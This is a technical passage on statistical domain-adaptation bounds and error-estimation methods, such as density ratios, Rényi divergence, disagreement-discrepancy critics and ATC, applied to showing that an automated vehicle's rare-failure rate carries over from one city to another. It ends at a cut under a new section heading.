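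Some differences between areas, such as tram lines, can be found on a map, but a similarity claim also has to cover conditions that nobody has listed. Checking for these takes so much sampling that using a ratio loses most of its advantage. To show with 95% confidence that unseen conditions make up less than 1 in 100,000 target scenarios, an operator must record about 300,000 scenarios in the target area and find nothing new. If the system drove 300,000 scenarios there without failing, that would show directly, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

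| What the operator wants to show in the target | What must not occur | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen conditions are rarer than 1 in 100,000 | Any condition absent from the source | About 300,000 |
| Failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000 | Any failure | About 300,000 |

The numbers match because each test limits the rate of an event that has not yet happened, and the rule of three applies to any such event. In practice, the search for new conditions is likely to go worse. Most new conditions are harmless, so 300,000 scenarios in a new city will almost certainly contain some, and the operator then has to argue about each one. Even if new conditions occurred at half the limit, or 1 in 200,000 scenarios, the sample would have only a 22% chance of containing none.

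Human drivers in cars with cameras can look for new conditions before the automated system carries a passenger, which is an advantage over testing for failures. The risk to the public is then that of ordinary driving, and many cars can record at once.

As with measured distances, the result depends on how finely the operator divides conditions into categories. Broad categories hide new conditions, while very fine ones make almost every condition count as new. The categories must be fine enough that the failure rate within each carries over from one area to the other, and the operator cannot confirm this by counting scenarios.

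### Records that could replace the sampling

Existing records can sometimes supply the counts. Thirty years of hourly weather observations contain about 263,000 hours, close to the 300,000 that the rule of three requires, although each hour adds less evidence than an independent observation would because neighbouring hours have similar weather. A complete road map is even better because it lists every tram line and roundabout, so there is no sampling error for the features it covers. Road-work permits, traffic counts, and recordings from other companies' fleets could also help.

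Such records can replace trial drives if they cover the condition in question, describe it in the same way for both cities, and are complete enough that a condition missing from the records is also missing from the streets. The operator must also be able to convert them into shares of scenarios, because one roundabout among 10,000 junctions could account for 1% of scenarios if most of the traffic passes through it.

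Weather records show how often there is fog, and permits show how often lanes are closed, but neither shows how often a vehicle meets a closed lane in fog. The only certain limit is that a combination cannot be more common than its rarest part. If fewer than 1 in 100,000 scenarios have fog, then fewer than 1 in 100,000 have both fog and a closed lane. If both parts are common and the source never had them together, someone has to observe the combination or assume how the parts are related.

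Outside records are therefore most useful for conditions that public bodies already measure. They contain little information about local hand gestures, unusual delivery vehicles or unregistered street festivals. An operator could use them to justify a small remainder for weather and road layout, but would still need trial drives for everything else.

### Averages of the density ratio

The largest density ratio depends on a single condition, and it can be infinite even for two areas that hardly differ. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of equal width with centres 0.05 standard deviations apart. Far enough out in the tail, one curve is a million times as high as the other, though both are almost zero there.

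The *Rényi divergence* replaces the largest ratio with a kind of average. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove that if the right responses are the same in both areas, any fixed rule $h$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\big(d_\alpha\,\varepsilon_S(h)\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}},\qquad d_\alpha=\Big[\sum_x D_T(x)\Big(\frac{D_T(x)}{D_S(x)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

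The order $\alpha$ can be any number above 1. At order 2, $d_\alpha$ is the average of the density ratio over target inputs. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $d_\alpha$ approaches the largest ratio. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by separate averages of its factors.

For the four conditions without trams, and a source failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives these ceilings.

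| Order $\alpha$ | $d_\alpha$ | Ceiling on failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 330 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 2.2 |
| Infinite | 2 | 2 |

The low orders give loose bounds because of the exponent. At order 2 the bound is a square root, and the square root of 0.00001 is about 0.003. This looseness is mostly unavoidable, since Mansour and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower limit. For the same order-2 value of 1.09, their construction gives a target in which the system fails 96 times per 100,000 scenarios. The situations that cause failures become 96 times as common there, but they were so rare in the source that the average ratio barely changes.

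For the two bell curves, the Rényi bound is tightest at an intermediate order of about 96, where it limits the target rate to 1.27 in 100,000 even though the largest ratio is infinite. The additive bound is about 2,000 in 100,000. But if any target condition is entirely absent from the source, $d_\alpha$ is infinite at every order and the Rényi bound gives no limit. The inequality with a remainder still gives a ceiling of about 0.01 for a city with 1% trams.

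Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, reach a similar conclusion about small changes in a model. They study how much a rare event's probability can change, as a proportion, when a parameter changes. The standard limit, from the Cramér–Rao inequality, grows with one over the square root of the event's probability, and they call it "rather useless" for rare events. For a bell curve whose centre shifts and an event of probability 1 in 100,000, the standard limit is about 316 per standard deviation of shift, while the limit based on Rényi divergence is about 4.8. Under the Rényi limit, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations can change the probability by roughly a quarter, in line with the 1.27 above.

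Density ratios can also be used to estimate the target failure rate from the source record. *Importance weighting* counts each source scenario in proportion to its density ratio, so a failure on a wet night counts twice and a failure on a dry day counts 0.83 times. With the correct ratios, the weighted failure rate equals the target rate on average. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) study how far an estimate from a finite sample can be from that average. They show that the variance of the weights is $d_2-1$, or about 0.09 for the four conditions.

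Their bound for a fixed rule has several versions, which give very different limits when failures are rare. Suppose the system completes a million source scenarios without failing. At 95% confidence, the simplest version limits the target failure rate to 256 in 100,000, because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare. A sharper version, whose allowance for chance is smaller when the target failure rate is low, gives 1.9 in 100,000. Applying the rule of three to the source and doubling the result is simpler still, and gives 0.6 in 100,000.

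The weights become a problem when conditions that are rare in the source are much more common in the target. Suppose fog makes up 1 in 100,000 source scenarios and 1% of target scenarios, so each foggy source scenario has a weight of 1,000. A million source scenarios include about ten with fog. One failure among those ten raises the target's estimated failure rate by 100 per 100,000, but if there are no failures among them, fog adds nothing to the estimate.

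Cortes and colleagues demonstrated the problem on an artificial learning task whose source and target were both pairs of bell curves. When the source curves were 0.3 times as wide as the target curves, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. At 0.75 times the width, learning succeeded fairly quickly. The variance of the weights is finite only when the source is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target. Practitioners often cap large weights to stabilise the estimate, but capping the largest 1% made the results worse here, and in a safety case a cap would hide the conditions that most need attention.

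All of this assumes the density ratios are known. According to *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, estimating them is as hard as estimating a whole probability distribution, which is very hard when inputs have many features. Using a short list of weather and road conditions avoids that difficulty but requires assuming that nothing outside the list affects failures.

### Evidence that transfers in one direction

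Total variation and the HΔH-divergence are the same in both directions, but evidence often transfers better in one direction than the other. In the four-condition example, the largest density ratio is 2 when evidence from the drier city is applied to the wetter one. In the opposite direction it is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, so a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in the wetter city guarantees a rate of at most 1.2 in 100,000 in the drier one. If the wetter city also has trams, its record still covers every condition in the drier city, with a largest ratio of about 1.21, but the drier city's record contains no evidence about trams. An operator who wants to use evidence elsewhere therefore has a reason to gather it in a city with varied conditions.

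Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, build the same asymmetry into a measure that takes account of the class of rules. They work with excess error, which is a rule's error minus the smallest error of any rule in $H$. Write $\mathcal E_S(h)$ and $\mathcal E_T(h)$ for the excess errors in the source and target. A number $\rho$ is a *transfer exponent* if, for some constant $C$, every rule in $H$ satisfies

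$$\mathcal E_T(h)\;\le\;\big(C\,\mathcal E_S(h)\big)^{1/\rho}$$

An exponent of 1 means that a small excess error in the source guarantees a proportionally small one in the target. Larger exponents weaken the guarantee.

One of their examples can be read as a braking problem. Suppose a system should brake when urgency exceeds a certain threshold, but its own threshold is slightly too high, so it fails to brake in scenes just above the correct one. Measure urgency above the correct threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. In city B, scenes are spread evenly over this scale. In city A, borderline scenes are scarce, and the number of scenes rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold. A system whose threshold is too high by $t$ is then wrong in a share $t$ of B's scenes but only $t^2$ of A's. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 in A is therefore compatible with 316 in 100,000 in B. The exponent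 from A to B is 2. From B to A it is 1, and the error rate in A is never higher than in B.

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent $\rho$ to mean that $n$ source examples are as useful as about $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples. With an exponent of 2, a million scenes from A are as useful as about a thousand from B. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the best possible learner does no better, up to a constant factor, than one that uses only the more informative of the two data sets. Once there are a few thousand labelled scenes from B, the million from A would add little.

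Because the exponent depends on the class of rules, it can be unaffected by differences that make density ratios infinite. In another of their examples, the source and target inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, so no input occurs in both. The rules are flat boundaries through the centre, and each rule makes the same proportion of errors on both spheres. The exponent is therefore 1, and transfer is easy. The exponent can also be below 1 when the source has more borderline cases than the target, which makes the source better to learn from.

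An operator would find it hard to use the exponent as a ceiling on excess error in the target. For rare failures, the exponent must be very close to 1 to give a useful ceiling. With $C=1$ and a source excess error of 1 in 100,000, an exponent of 1.1 allows a target excess error of 2.8 in 100,000, and an exponent of 1.5 allows 46 in 100,000. Calculating the exponent requires the target excess error of every rule in $H$. The main theorems also assume that the best rule for the source is also a best rule for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe give learning procedures that need no estimate of the exponent, though they describe some as theoretical. Dong and colleagues credit the exponent with overcoming the symmetry of earlier distances, but consider the resulting bounds too pessimistic because they cover the worst rule in the class.

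### New areas that are mixtures of old ones

The most favourable case needs neither a distance nor a ratio. Suppose that scenarios in the new area, together with their outcomes, are distributed exactly as if someone had drawn a share $\lambda_1$ of them from one old area, $\lambda_2$ from another, and so on. The failure rate of a fixed system is then the weighted average of its old rates:

$$P_T=\sum_i\lambda_iP_i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_T(F)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,P_i(F)\;\le\;\max_iP_i(F)$$

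Suppose the system fails once per 100,000 scenarios in one old area and three times per 100,000 in another. If the new area's scenarios are a mixture of 70% from the first and 30% from the second, the failure rate there is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 per 100,000. If every old rate is below the acceptable limit, the rate in any mixture is too, so the operator does not need to know the weights.

Mansour and colleagues studied a harder version, in which each source has its own rule and the learner must combine those rules. Averaging the rules with fixed weights can give an error of one half even when each rule is perfect in its own source. Weighting each rule by how likely the input is in its source solves the problem. An operator who runs one version of the software in every city has no rules to combine, so they can use the simple average.

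Real cities will rarely be exact mixtures of others, but a bound on ratios also works for approximate mixtures. If no event is more than $r$ times as likely in the new area as in some mixture of the old ones, the new area's failure rate is at most $r$ times the weighted average for that mixture. Mansour and colleagues proved a similar result using the Rényi divergence between the target and the nearest mixture, and the guarantee in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) also depends on that divergence. Adding source areas can only help, because a condition missing from one may be present in another. If a second old city has trams in 4% of its scenarios, a mixture that gives it a weight of one quarter has them in 1%, the same as the new city.

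However, mixing cities does not produce new combinations of conditions. If one old city has snow but no trams, and another has trams but no snow, no mixture of the two contains a tram in the snow. The requirement that outcomes match also matters, because the average would be wrong for a new city that had the same mix of streets and weather as two old ones but a different rule about turning on red.

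*Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (Halin, Piérard and colleagues, 2024) uses the mixture idea to define an ODD as a set of probability distributions in which a system can operate safely. Unlike the usual list of conditions, this definition includes how often conditions occur. For a system that can adapt to any mixture of its source areas, the ODD is the *convex hull* of the source distributions, which is the set of all their mixtures.

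Their test for whether a new area belongs to the hull starts with a neural network that estimates a probability distribution over six weather variables, such as fog density and rain, from each camera image. It estimates a distribution because a single image is often compatible with several kinds of weather. Averaging these distributions over all images from an area gives the area's weather profile. A least-squares calculation then finds the mixture of source profiles closest to the target profile, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A large gap between this mixture and the target profile indicates that the target lies outside the hull.

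Halin and colleagues tested the method on images from the driving simulator CARLA. They mixed three source areas, with 27, 21 and 26 images, in proportions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They then added weather from outside all three areas at 11 levels of contamination, in 330 runs. Without contamination, the method recovered the proportions almost exactly, and the gap was effective at revealing targets outside the hull. However, the uncontaminated target appears to have been made by reweighting the source images, which would make its profile an exact mixture by construction. Fresh images from a real city would add sampling error.

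If the weather in the new area is not a mixture of the old areas' weather, the new area as a whole cannot be a mixture of the old areas. But matching weather does not show that streets, traffic, rules or outcomes also match. Rare failures can also depend on much smaller amounts of contamination than the experiment seems to have tested. If its 11 levels were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the smallest nonzero level was 10% of the target. For failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000, an unseen share of even 0.1% could raise the rate a hundredfold.

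## Other distances, and bounds computed without target labels

Ratio bounds suit rare failures, but they need a list of conditions and a count of each condition in each city. Most later researchers kept the sum in Theorem 2 and looked for a better distance to use in it. Some of the new distances handle errors of different sizes or tolerate small changes in the input, and others concern one system instead of every pair of rules in $H$. They do less to address $\lambda$. Of the 24 bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulated, 16 contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

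### Errors of different sizes

Theorem 2 counts every response as simply right or wrong. An engineer may also care how wrong it is, such as how many metres past the line a car stops. In 2009 Mansour and colleagues defined the *discrepancy distance* for such cases. Let the loss $L$ measure how far apart two responses are. The distance is the largest change, between source and target, in the average loss of one rule measured against another:

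$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)=\max_{h,h'\in H}\big|E_{D_S}L(h,h')-E_{D_T}L(h,h')\big|$$

An operator can estimate the discrepancy distance from unlabelled scenes if the loss is bounded and the hypothesis class $H$ is not too complex. With a million scenes from each city and a maximum loss of 1, the part of the allowance for sampling error that does not depend on $H$ is about 0.009 at 95% confidence.

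Their bound also replaces $\lambda$. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best rules in $H$ for the source and the target, and let $\varepsilon$ now stand for average loss. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S,D_T)+\varepsilon_S(h_S^*,h_T^*)+\varepsilon_T(h_T^*)$$

If city B is an exact copy of city A and the system uses the best rule, this bound equals the system's own error, whereas Theorem 2 gives three times that error. But for yes-or-no decisions and a system with no errors in the source, this bound is never lower than Theorem 2. The system and $h_S^*$ then agree throughout the source, so the last two terms add up to the source error of $h_T^*$ plus its target error, and $\lambda$ is the smallest value such a sum can take. An operator with a very good record in city A is close to this case. The last two terms also require target labels.

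### Averages over many rules

The HΔH-divergence depends on the worst pair of rules in $H$. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, use an average instead. PAC-Bayes theory studies a system that draws a rule at random for each input, using a set of probabilities $\rho$. Draw two rules independently. Let $d(\rho)$ be how often they disagree and $e(\rho)$ how often both are wrong. On any input, the two rules make one error between them if they disagree and two if both are wrong, so the average error of a rule is $\tfrac12 d(\rho)+e(\rho)$. Comparing the two areas gives

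$$\varepsilon_T(\rho)\le\varepsilon_S(\rho)+\tfrac12\big|d_T(\rho)-d_S(\rho)\big|+\big|e_T(\rho)-e_S(\rho)\big|$$

Averages are much easier to estimate than maxima. If the operator fixes $\rho$ in advance and has a million scenes from each city, sampling adds only about 0.0023 to the bound, however rich $H$ is, whereas the sampling term in Theorem 2 was 68 for a class of VC dimension 10 million. The last term replaces $\lambda$, and $e_T(\rho)$ requires target labels.

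The guarantee covers the average error of the rules, and the rule in the car may behave quite differently from that average. In the earlier example with a clear road, a pedestrian at the kerb and a pedestrian on the crossing, if the four threshold rules have equal weight, their average error is 32.5% in both cities and both correction terms are 0. If braking for the pedestrian at the kerb then becomes an error in the target, the average error stays at 32.5%, because half the rules were wrong about the kerb before the change and the other half are wrong after it. But the rule that brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb or on the crossing, which made no errors before the change, is now wrong 30% of the time.

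If $\rho$ puts all its weight on the deployed system, the bound is as uninformative as Theorem 2 is when $H$ contains only that system. Redko and colleagues also list a 2016 PAC-Bayes bound that multiplies the source error instead of adding to it, but it too has a term that cannot be estimated.

### Small movements of the input

Total variation treats two scenes as entirely different if they differ at all, whereas the *Wasserstein distance* $W_1$ accounts for how much they differ. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance one would have to move source scenes to turn them into the target's scenes. If every gap in traffic is 0.2 seconds shorter in B than in A, then $W_1$ for the gaps is 0.2 seconds, even if no gap length occurs in both cities.

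Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+2K\,W_1(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

if the output of every rule in $H$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. They also assume the same labelling rule in both domains. An earlier bound in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) makes a different smoothness assumption.

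Driving decisions often lack this smoothness. Suppose a car needs 4.0 seconds to turn left across oncoming traffic. In city A the next oncoming car always arrives after 4.1 seconds, and in city B after 3.9. Turning is safe in A and causes a crash in B, although $W_1$ between the two cities' arrival times is only 0.2 seconds.

Let each rule output a number from 0 (wait) to 1 (turn). If $K$ is below 5 per second, no rule can change from 1 to 0 within 0.2 seconds, so $\lambda$ is $1-0.2K$. Adding the distance term, $0.4K$, gives $1+0.2K$. If $K$ is 5 or more, $\lambda$ is 0, but the distance term is at least 2. The bound is therefore vacuous for every $K$. Moving both arrival times closer to 4.0 seconds doesn't help, because the $K$ needed to make $\lambda$ zero rises in inverse proportion to the gap between them.

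Shen and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild because the usual components of neural networks are smooth in this sense. A network's scores may be smooth, but the decision is abrupt if the car turns whenever a score passes a threshold. Some harms do grow smoothly. When a car brakes slightly too late, the square of its impact speed is proportional to the missing stopping distance, so a Wasserstein bound on the squared speed could be informative. In the left turn, the harm may not grow smoothly, because the oncoming car may arrive at full speed.

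Several Wasserstein bounds have no $\lambda$, but each has other limitations. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) assumes one labelling rule for both domains and multiplies the distance by a measure of the loss's complexity, which depends on that rule. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) has one version that compares inputs together with their correct responses, and another that compares inputs alone but includes $\lambda$. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) has no term for how close the best source and target rules are, again under smoothness assumptions. At its convergence rate, halving the sampling error in $W_1$ with 20 features takes about a million times as many scenes.

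### Distances for one system

For a single deployed system, the distance need not consider every pair of rules. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, fix the system $h$ and search only for a rival $h'$:

$$d_{h,H}=\sup_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\varepsilon_S(h,h')\big]$$

This *disparity discrepancy* can replace half the HΔH-divergence in Theorem 2. It has no absolute value, so a fall in disagreement from A to B does not increase it. In the three-condition example, the bound for "always brake" drops from 0.6 to 0.5, while the true error is 0.4. The other bounds stay the same. The improvement may vanish for a rich class, because if $H$ contains a rival that agrees with the system everywhere in A and disagrees with it everywhere in B, the distance is 1.

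Their main bound uses the classifier's scores rather than only its predicted labels. A correct answer counts as a partial error if its score beats the runner-up's by less than a chosen margin. This makes the sampling terms easier to control, but it can make a system with a good safety record look much worse. If a system fails once in 100,000 scenes but has almost no margin in one scene in 1,000, its source loss is about 100 times its failure rate.

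Another family, the *f-divergences*, averages some convex function of the density ratio. It includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, derive a bound for the whole family and state that $\lambda$ must be negligible for adaptation to work. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, found a mistake in the accompanying proof that the new distance never exceeds the f-divergence itself. Their corrected distance does have this property. In its KL version it is

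$$D_{h,H}=\sup_{h'\in H,\;t}\Big[t\,\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\log E_{D_S}e^{t\,\mathbf 1[h\ne h']}\Big],\qquad \varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\sqrt{2D_{h,H}}+\lambda$$

where $\mathbf 1[h\ne h']$ is 1 when the two rules disagree and 0 otherwise.

The square root makes the bound loose when the distance is small. In the four-condition example from the previous section, the KL divergence from the drier to the wetter city is 0.039. Using that value for $D_{h,H}$ adds 0.28 to the source error, more than the 0.10 from total variation. Wang and Mao get a tighter bound by considering only rules with a low source error. In the most favourable case, the addition is at most 0.79 times the divergence, or about 0.031. That still allows about 3,100 failures per 100,000 scenarios, while the ratio bound allowed 2.

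| Bound | Assumptions | Terms that need target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy distance | The loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality (squared error does not) | Error of the best target rule, and its disagreement with the best source rule |
| PAC-Bayes | Yes-or-no decisions by a rule drawn at random | Change in how often two rules are both wrong |
| Wasserstein | Every rule changes smoothly with the input, and both areas share one labelling rule | $\lambda$ |
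| Margin | Rules give scores | $\lambda$, with narrow wins counted as partial errors |
| f-divergence (KL version) | The loss lies between 0 and 1 and obeys the triangle inequality | $\lambda$ |

These distances have been most useful for training. On Office-31, a set of office-object photographs from three sources, a network trained only on source labels had 76.1% accuracy on the target. In Wang and Mao's comparison, Zhang and colleagues' method reached 88.9%, Acuna and colleagues' method reached 89.5%, and the best of Wang and Mao's own methods reached 90.1%. A training method only has to reduce the error, so it can work without a value for $\lambda$.

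### Training a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, remove $\lambda$ and put an assumption in its place. If $f$ is the true labelling rule, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)=\varepsilon_S(h)+\Delta(h,f),\qquad \Delta(h,h')=\varepsilon_T(h,h')-\varepsilon_S(h,h')$$

They call $\Delta$ the *disagreement discrepancy*. Because $f$ is unknown in the target, they look for another rule, the *critic*, whose discrepancy with the system is at least as large as that of $f$. The disparity discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues uses the same search, but here the class of rules is deliberately small.

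An operator would first freeze the deployed network and run scenes from both cities through it, recording either its internal features or its final scores for each possible answer. The critic is a linear classifier that sees only those numbers. On source scenes, training penalises the critic for departing from the system's answer. On target scenes, it penalises the critic for repeating that answer. If $s_y$ is the critic's score for the system's answer and $\bar s$ its average score for the other answers, the target penalty is

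$$\frac{\log\!\big(1+e^{\,s_y-\bar s}\big)}{\log 2}$$

This penalty is at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with the system, and it is convex in the critic's scores, which makes training easier. The operator repeats the training from several starting points and keeps the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out scenes. True labels enter only through the system's source error. With $n_S$ source scenes and $n_T$ target scenes, the ceiling, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the assumption, is

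$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

The assumption is that $\Delta(h,f)\le\Delta(h,h')$, meaning that the true labels are no worse for the system than those of the worst rival classifier that training could find. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it by arguing that the true labels are not chosen to make a particular classifier fail. If every simple rule that fits the source data implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labeling rule. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound.

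It fails in the three-condition example. For the rule "brake at b and c", the best critic among the threshold rules is "never brake", whose disagreement with the system rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The ceiling is therefore 0.1, but the true error is 0.3 when braking at the kerb becomes wrong in the target. The ceiling is the same as if $\lambda$ had been left out of Theorem 2, because the critic is chosen without target labels and so does not reflect the change in when braking is correct.

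### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Other methods estimate the target error without bounding it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC sets a threshold on the network's confidence in its answers so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate. It then estimates the target error as the share of target examples below the same threshold. In the paper's experiments, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

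Rosenfeld and Garg compared their upper bound with ATC and other estimates on 11 image datasets, with shifts such as new hospitals, later satellite photographs, and drawings in place of photographs. The table gives results for networks not trained to make source and target look alike.

| Method | Average gap from true error (percentage points) | Shifts where it did not understate the error | Average shortfall where it did (percentage points) |
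|---|---|---|---|
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic using final scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic using final scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |

ATC is closest to the true error on average but understates it in 70% of cases, so it is a poor choice for a safety argument. Adding a margin learned from the other datasets raised its coverage to 94.4%, with the same average gap as the critic using final scores. When it still understated the error, it did so by almost 9 points.

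The 98.9% is consistent with one failure in 90 tests. Even if those tests were a random sample of all possible shifts, the bound's failure rate could be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence. Benchmarks are also a favourable sample in one respect, because a drawing of a bicycle and a photograph of one usually have the same label, whereas traffic law can change the right response to the same scene.

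Coverage for the critic using final scores fell to 75% when the networks came from domain-adversarial training, as Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted. A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ can tell the two areas apart with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$, so training that makes the areas hard to tell apart also keeps the critic's discrepancy small. An operator who had used such training to prepare a system for city B would have less reason to trust the ceiling.

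One can sometimes verify the assumption afterwards using target labels. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, Rosenfeld and Garg could verify it with near certainty in 55.7% of cases for internal features and 25.7% for final scores. But with those labels, one could also have measured the target error directly.

*Agreement-on-the-line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that on many benchmarks, plotting several networks' source accuracy against their target accuracy gives nearly a straight line, and plotting how often pairs of networks agree on source against how often they agree on target gives nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so one can draw the second line and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. The method can miss errors that the networks share. In the PAC-Bayes identity above, average error is half the disagreement plus the rate at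 which both rules are wrong, and one can measure only the disagreement from unlabelled data. If all the networks learned in Yonkers to turn right on red, they will agree perfectly in New York City, where that is illegal, and all be wrong.

Work from 2026 has not removed these weaknesses. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models as a stand-in for the missing labels, then applies a threshold much as ATC does. It acknowledges that the stand-in leads to "non-negligible estimation errors", which the threshold is meant to offset. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests ways of choosing among models that classify blood cells. When all cell types were equally common, choosing by agreement fell 0.051 short of the best choice, against 0.235 for choosing by source accuracy.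 Choosing by how evenly a model spread its predictions over the cell types matched the best choice, but it failed consistently once some types became more common than others. The paper did not test the agreement methods under that change, which matters here because the mix of scenes will almost always differ between two cities.

### Why no estimate works without assumptions

The two-worlds argument behind the impossibility theorems also applies to these estimates. Without any assumptions, the same data could come from a world where the system is right about every scene in city B or one where it is always wrong there, so the only valid upper bound on its error rate is 1. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore argue that anyone who relies on an estimate because it worked on past benchmarks implicitly assumes that the unknown condition that made it work will also hold for future shifts.

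*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but the target labels are randomly corrupted. Every distance in this section that compares only inputs is then 0, however many labels are corrupted. A small labelled sample from the target can reveal the corruption, because only one error rate needs to be estimated in this example.

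*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related guarantee, in which a model lists several possible answers and the list must contain the right one often enough. A list of every possible answer always meets this guarantee without target labels, just as 1 is always a valid upper bound on an error rate. If the relation between inputs and answers may change, a shorter list needs target labels or a further assumption, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

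### At one failure in 100,000

Error rates on the benchmarks are several per cent or more, and some target sets have as few as 68 examples, so the benchmarks cannot show how any of these methods behaves for a system that fails once in 100,000 scenarios. ATC's average gap of 6.7 percentage points would be 6,700 failures per 100,000. The gap would probably be smaller for a better system, since Rosenfeld and Garg found that the estimates get worse as target error rises, but it would have to shrink several thousandfold to be as small as the failure rate itself.

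ATC has a further difficulty with rare failures. With a million source scenes and ten failures, its threshold would separate the ten least confident scenes from the rest. Chance alone could have produced anything from about 5 to 18 failures at the same underlying rate, so the target estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two even if confidence behaved identically in both cities. Some of the worst failures may also be confident ones, since a system that misses a pedestrian entirely may still report high confidence that the road is clear.

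For the critic, reducing the sampling term to 1 in 100,000 at $\delta=1\%$ requires about 115 billion scenes from each city. A sharper inequality for rare events could greatly reduce that number, but the discrepancy would also have to be below 1 in 100,000. If a classifier can name the right city 50.05% of the time instead of 50%, the discrepancy is already 100 times too large.

The critic could still help an operator decide which scenes to examine. People could first label the scenes from city B where it disagrees with the system, because a different answer there would fit the record from city A almost as well. Labeling these scenes may uncover mistakes quickly, but estimating the failure rate would also require a random sample.

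## When the system's own actions change what it meets

All the bounds so far assume that each city has a fixed distribution of inputs and that the recorded inputs are independent draws from it. Driving breaks both assumptions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a system that acts in sequence influences the inputs it receives later. A car that brakes late records the next pedestrian at closer range, and a car that edges into a junction makes other drivers slow down or speed up.

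City B therefore has a different distribution of scenes for each system that might drive there. $D_T^h$ denotes the distribution that system $h$ produces. Theorem 2 still holds for $h$ if $D_S^h$ and $D_T^h$ replace $D_S$ and $D_T$, but it no longer covers every rule in $H$ at once, because another rule would produce other scenes. The joint optimal error $\lambda$ now includes the best rule's mistakes in scenes that a better driver would have avoided. The unlabelled sample from B has to come from $h$ driving there, because recordings of human drivers show the scenes that human drivers produce. If human drivers always wait for a large gap in traffic, the recordings don't show what happens after a car takes a small one.

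The scenarios a fleet meets are not independent, because it covers the same streets over and over. Suppose $n$ scenarios come in groups of $m$, and the outcomes of any two in a group have correlation $\rho$. By the standard formula for grouped samples, the $n$ scenarios provide as much information as about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For a million scenarios in groups of 1,000, with a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 91,000. If none contains a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 33 per million instead of 3.

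The usual calculation also leaves out what the vehicle encountered. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one safe mile through Manhattan's evening traffic, which puts an upper bound of 0.9 per mile on the fatality rate at 90% confidence. A safe mile on the same streets when they are empty at 3 a.m. gives the same bound. The paper's own safety metric requires data that follow the natural distribution of traffic where the vehicle is tested.

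### Small differences over many steps

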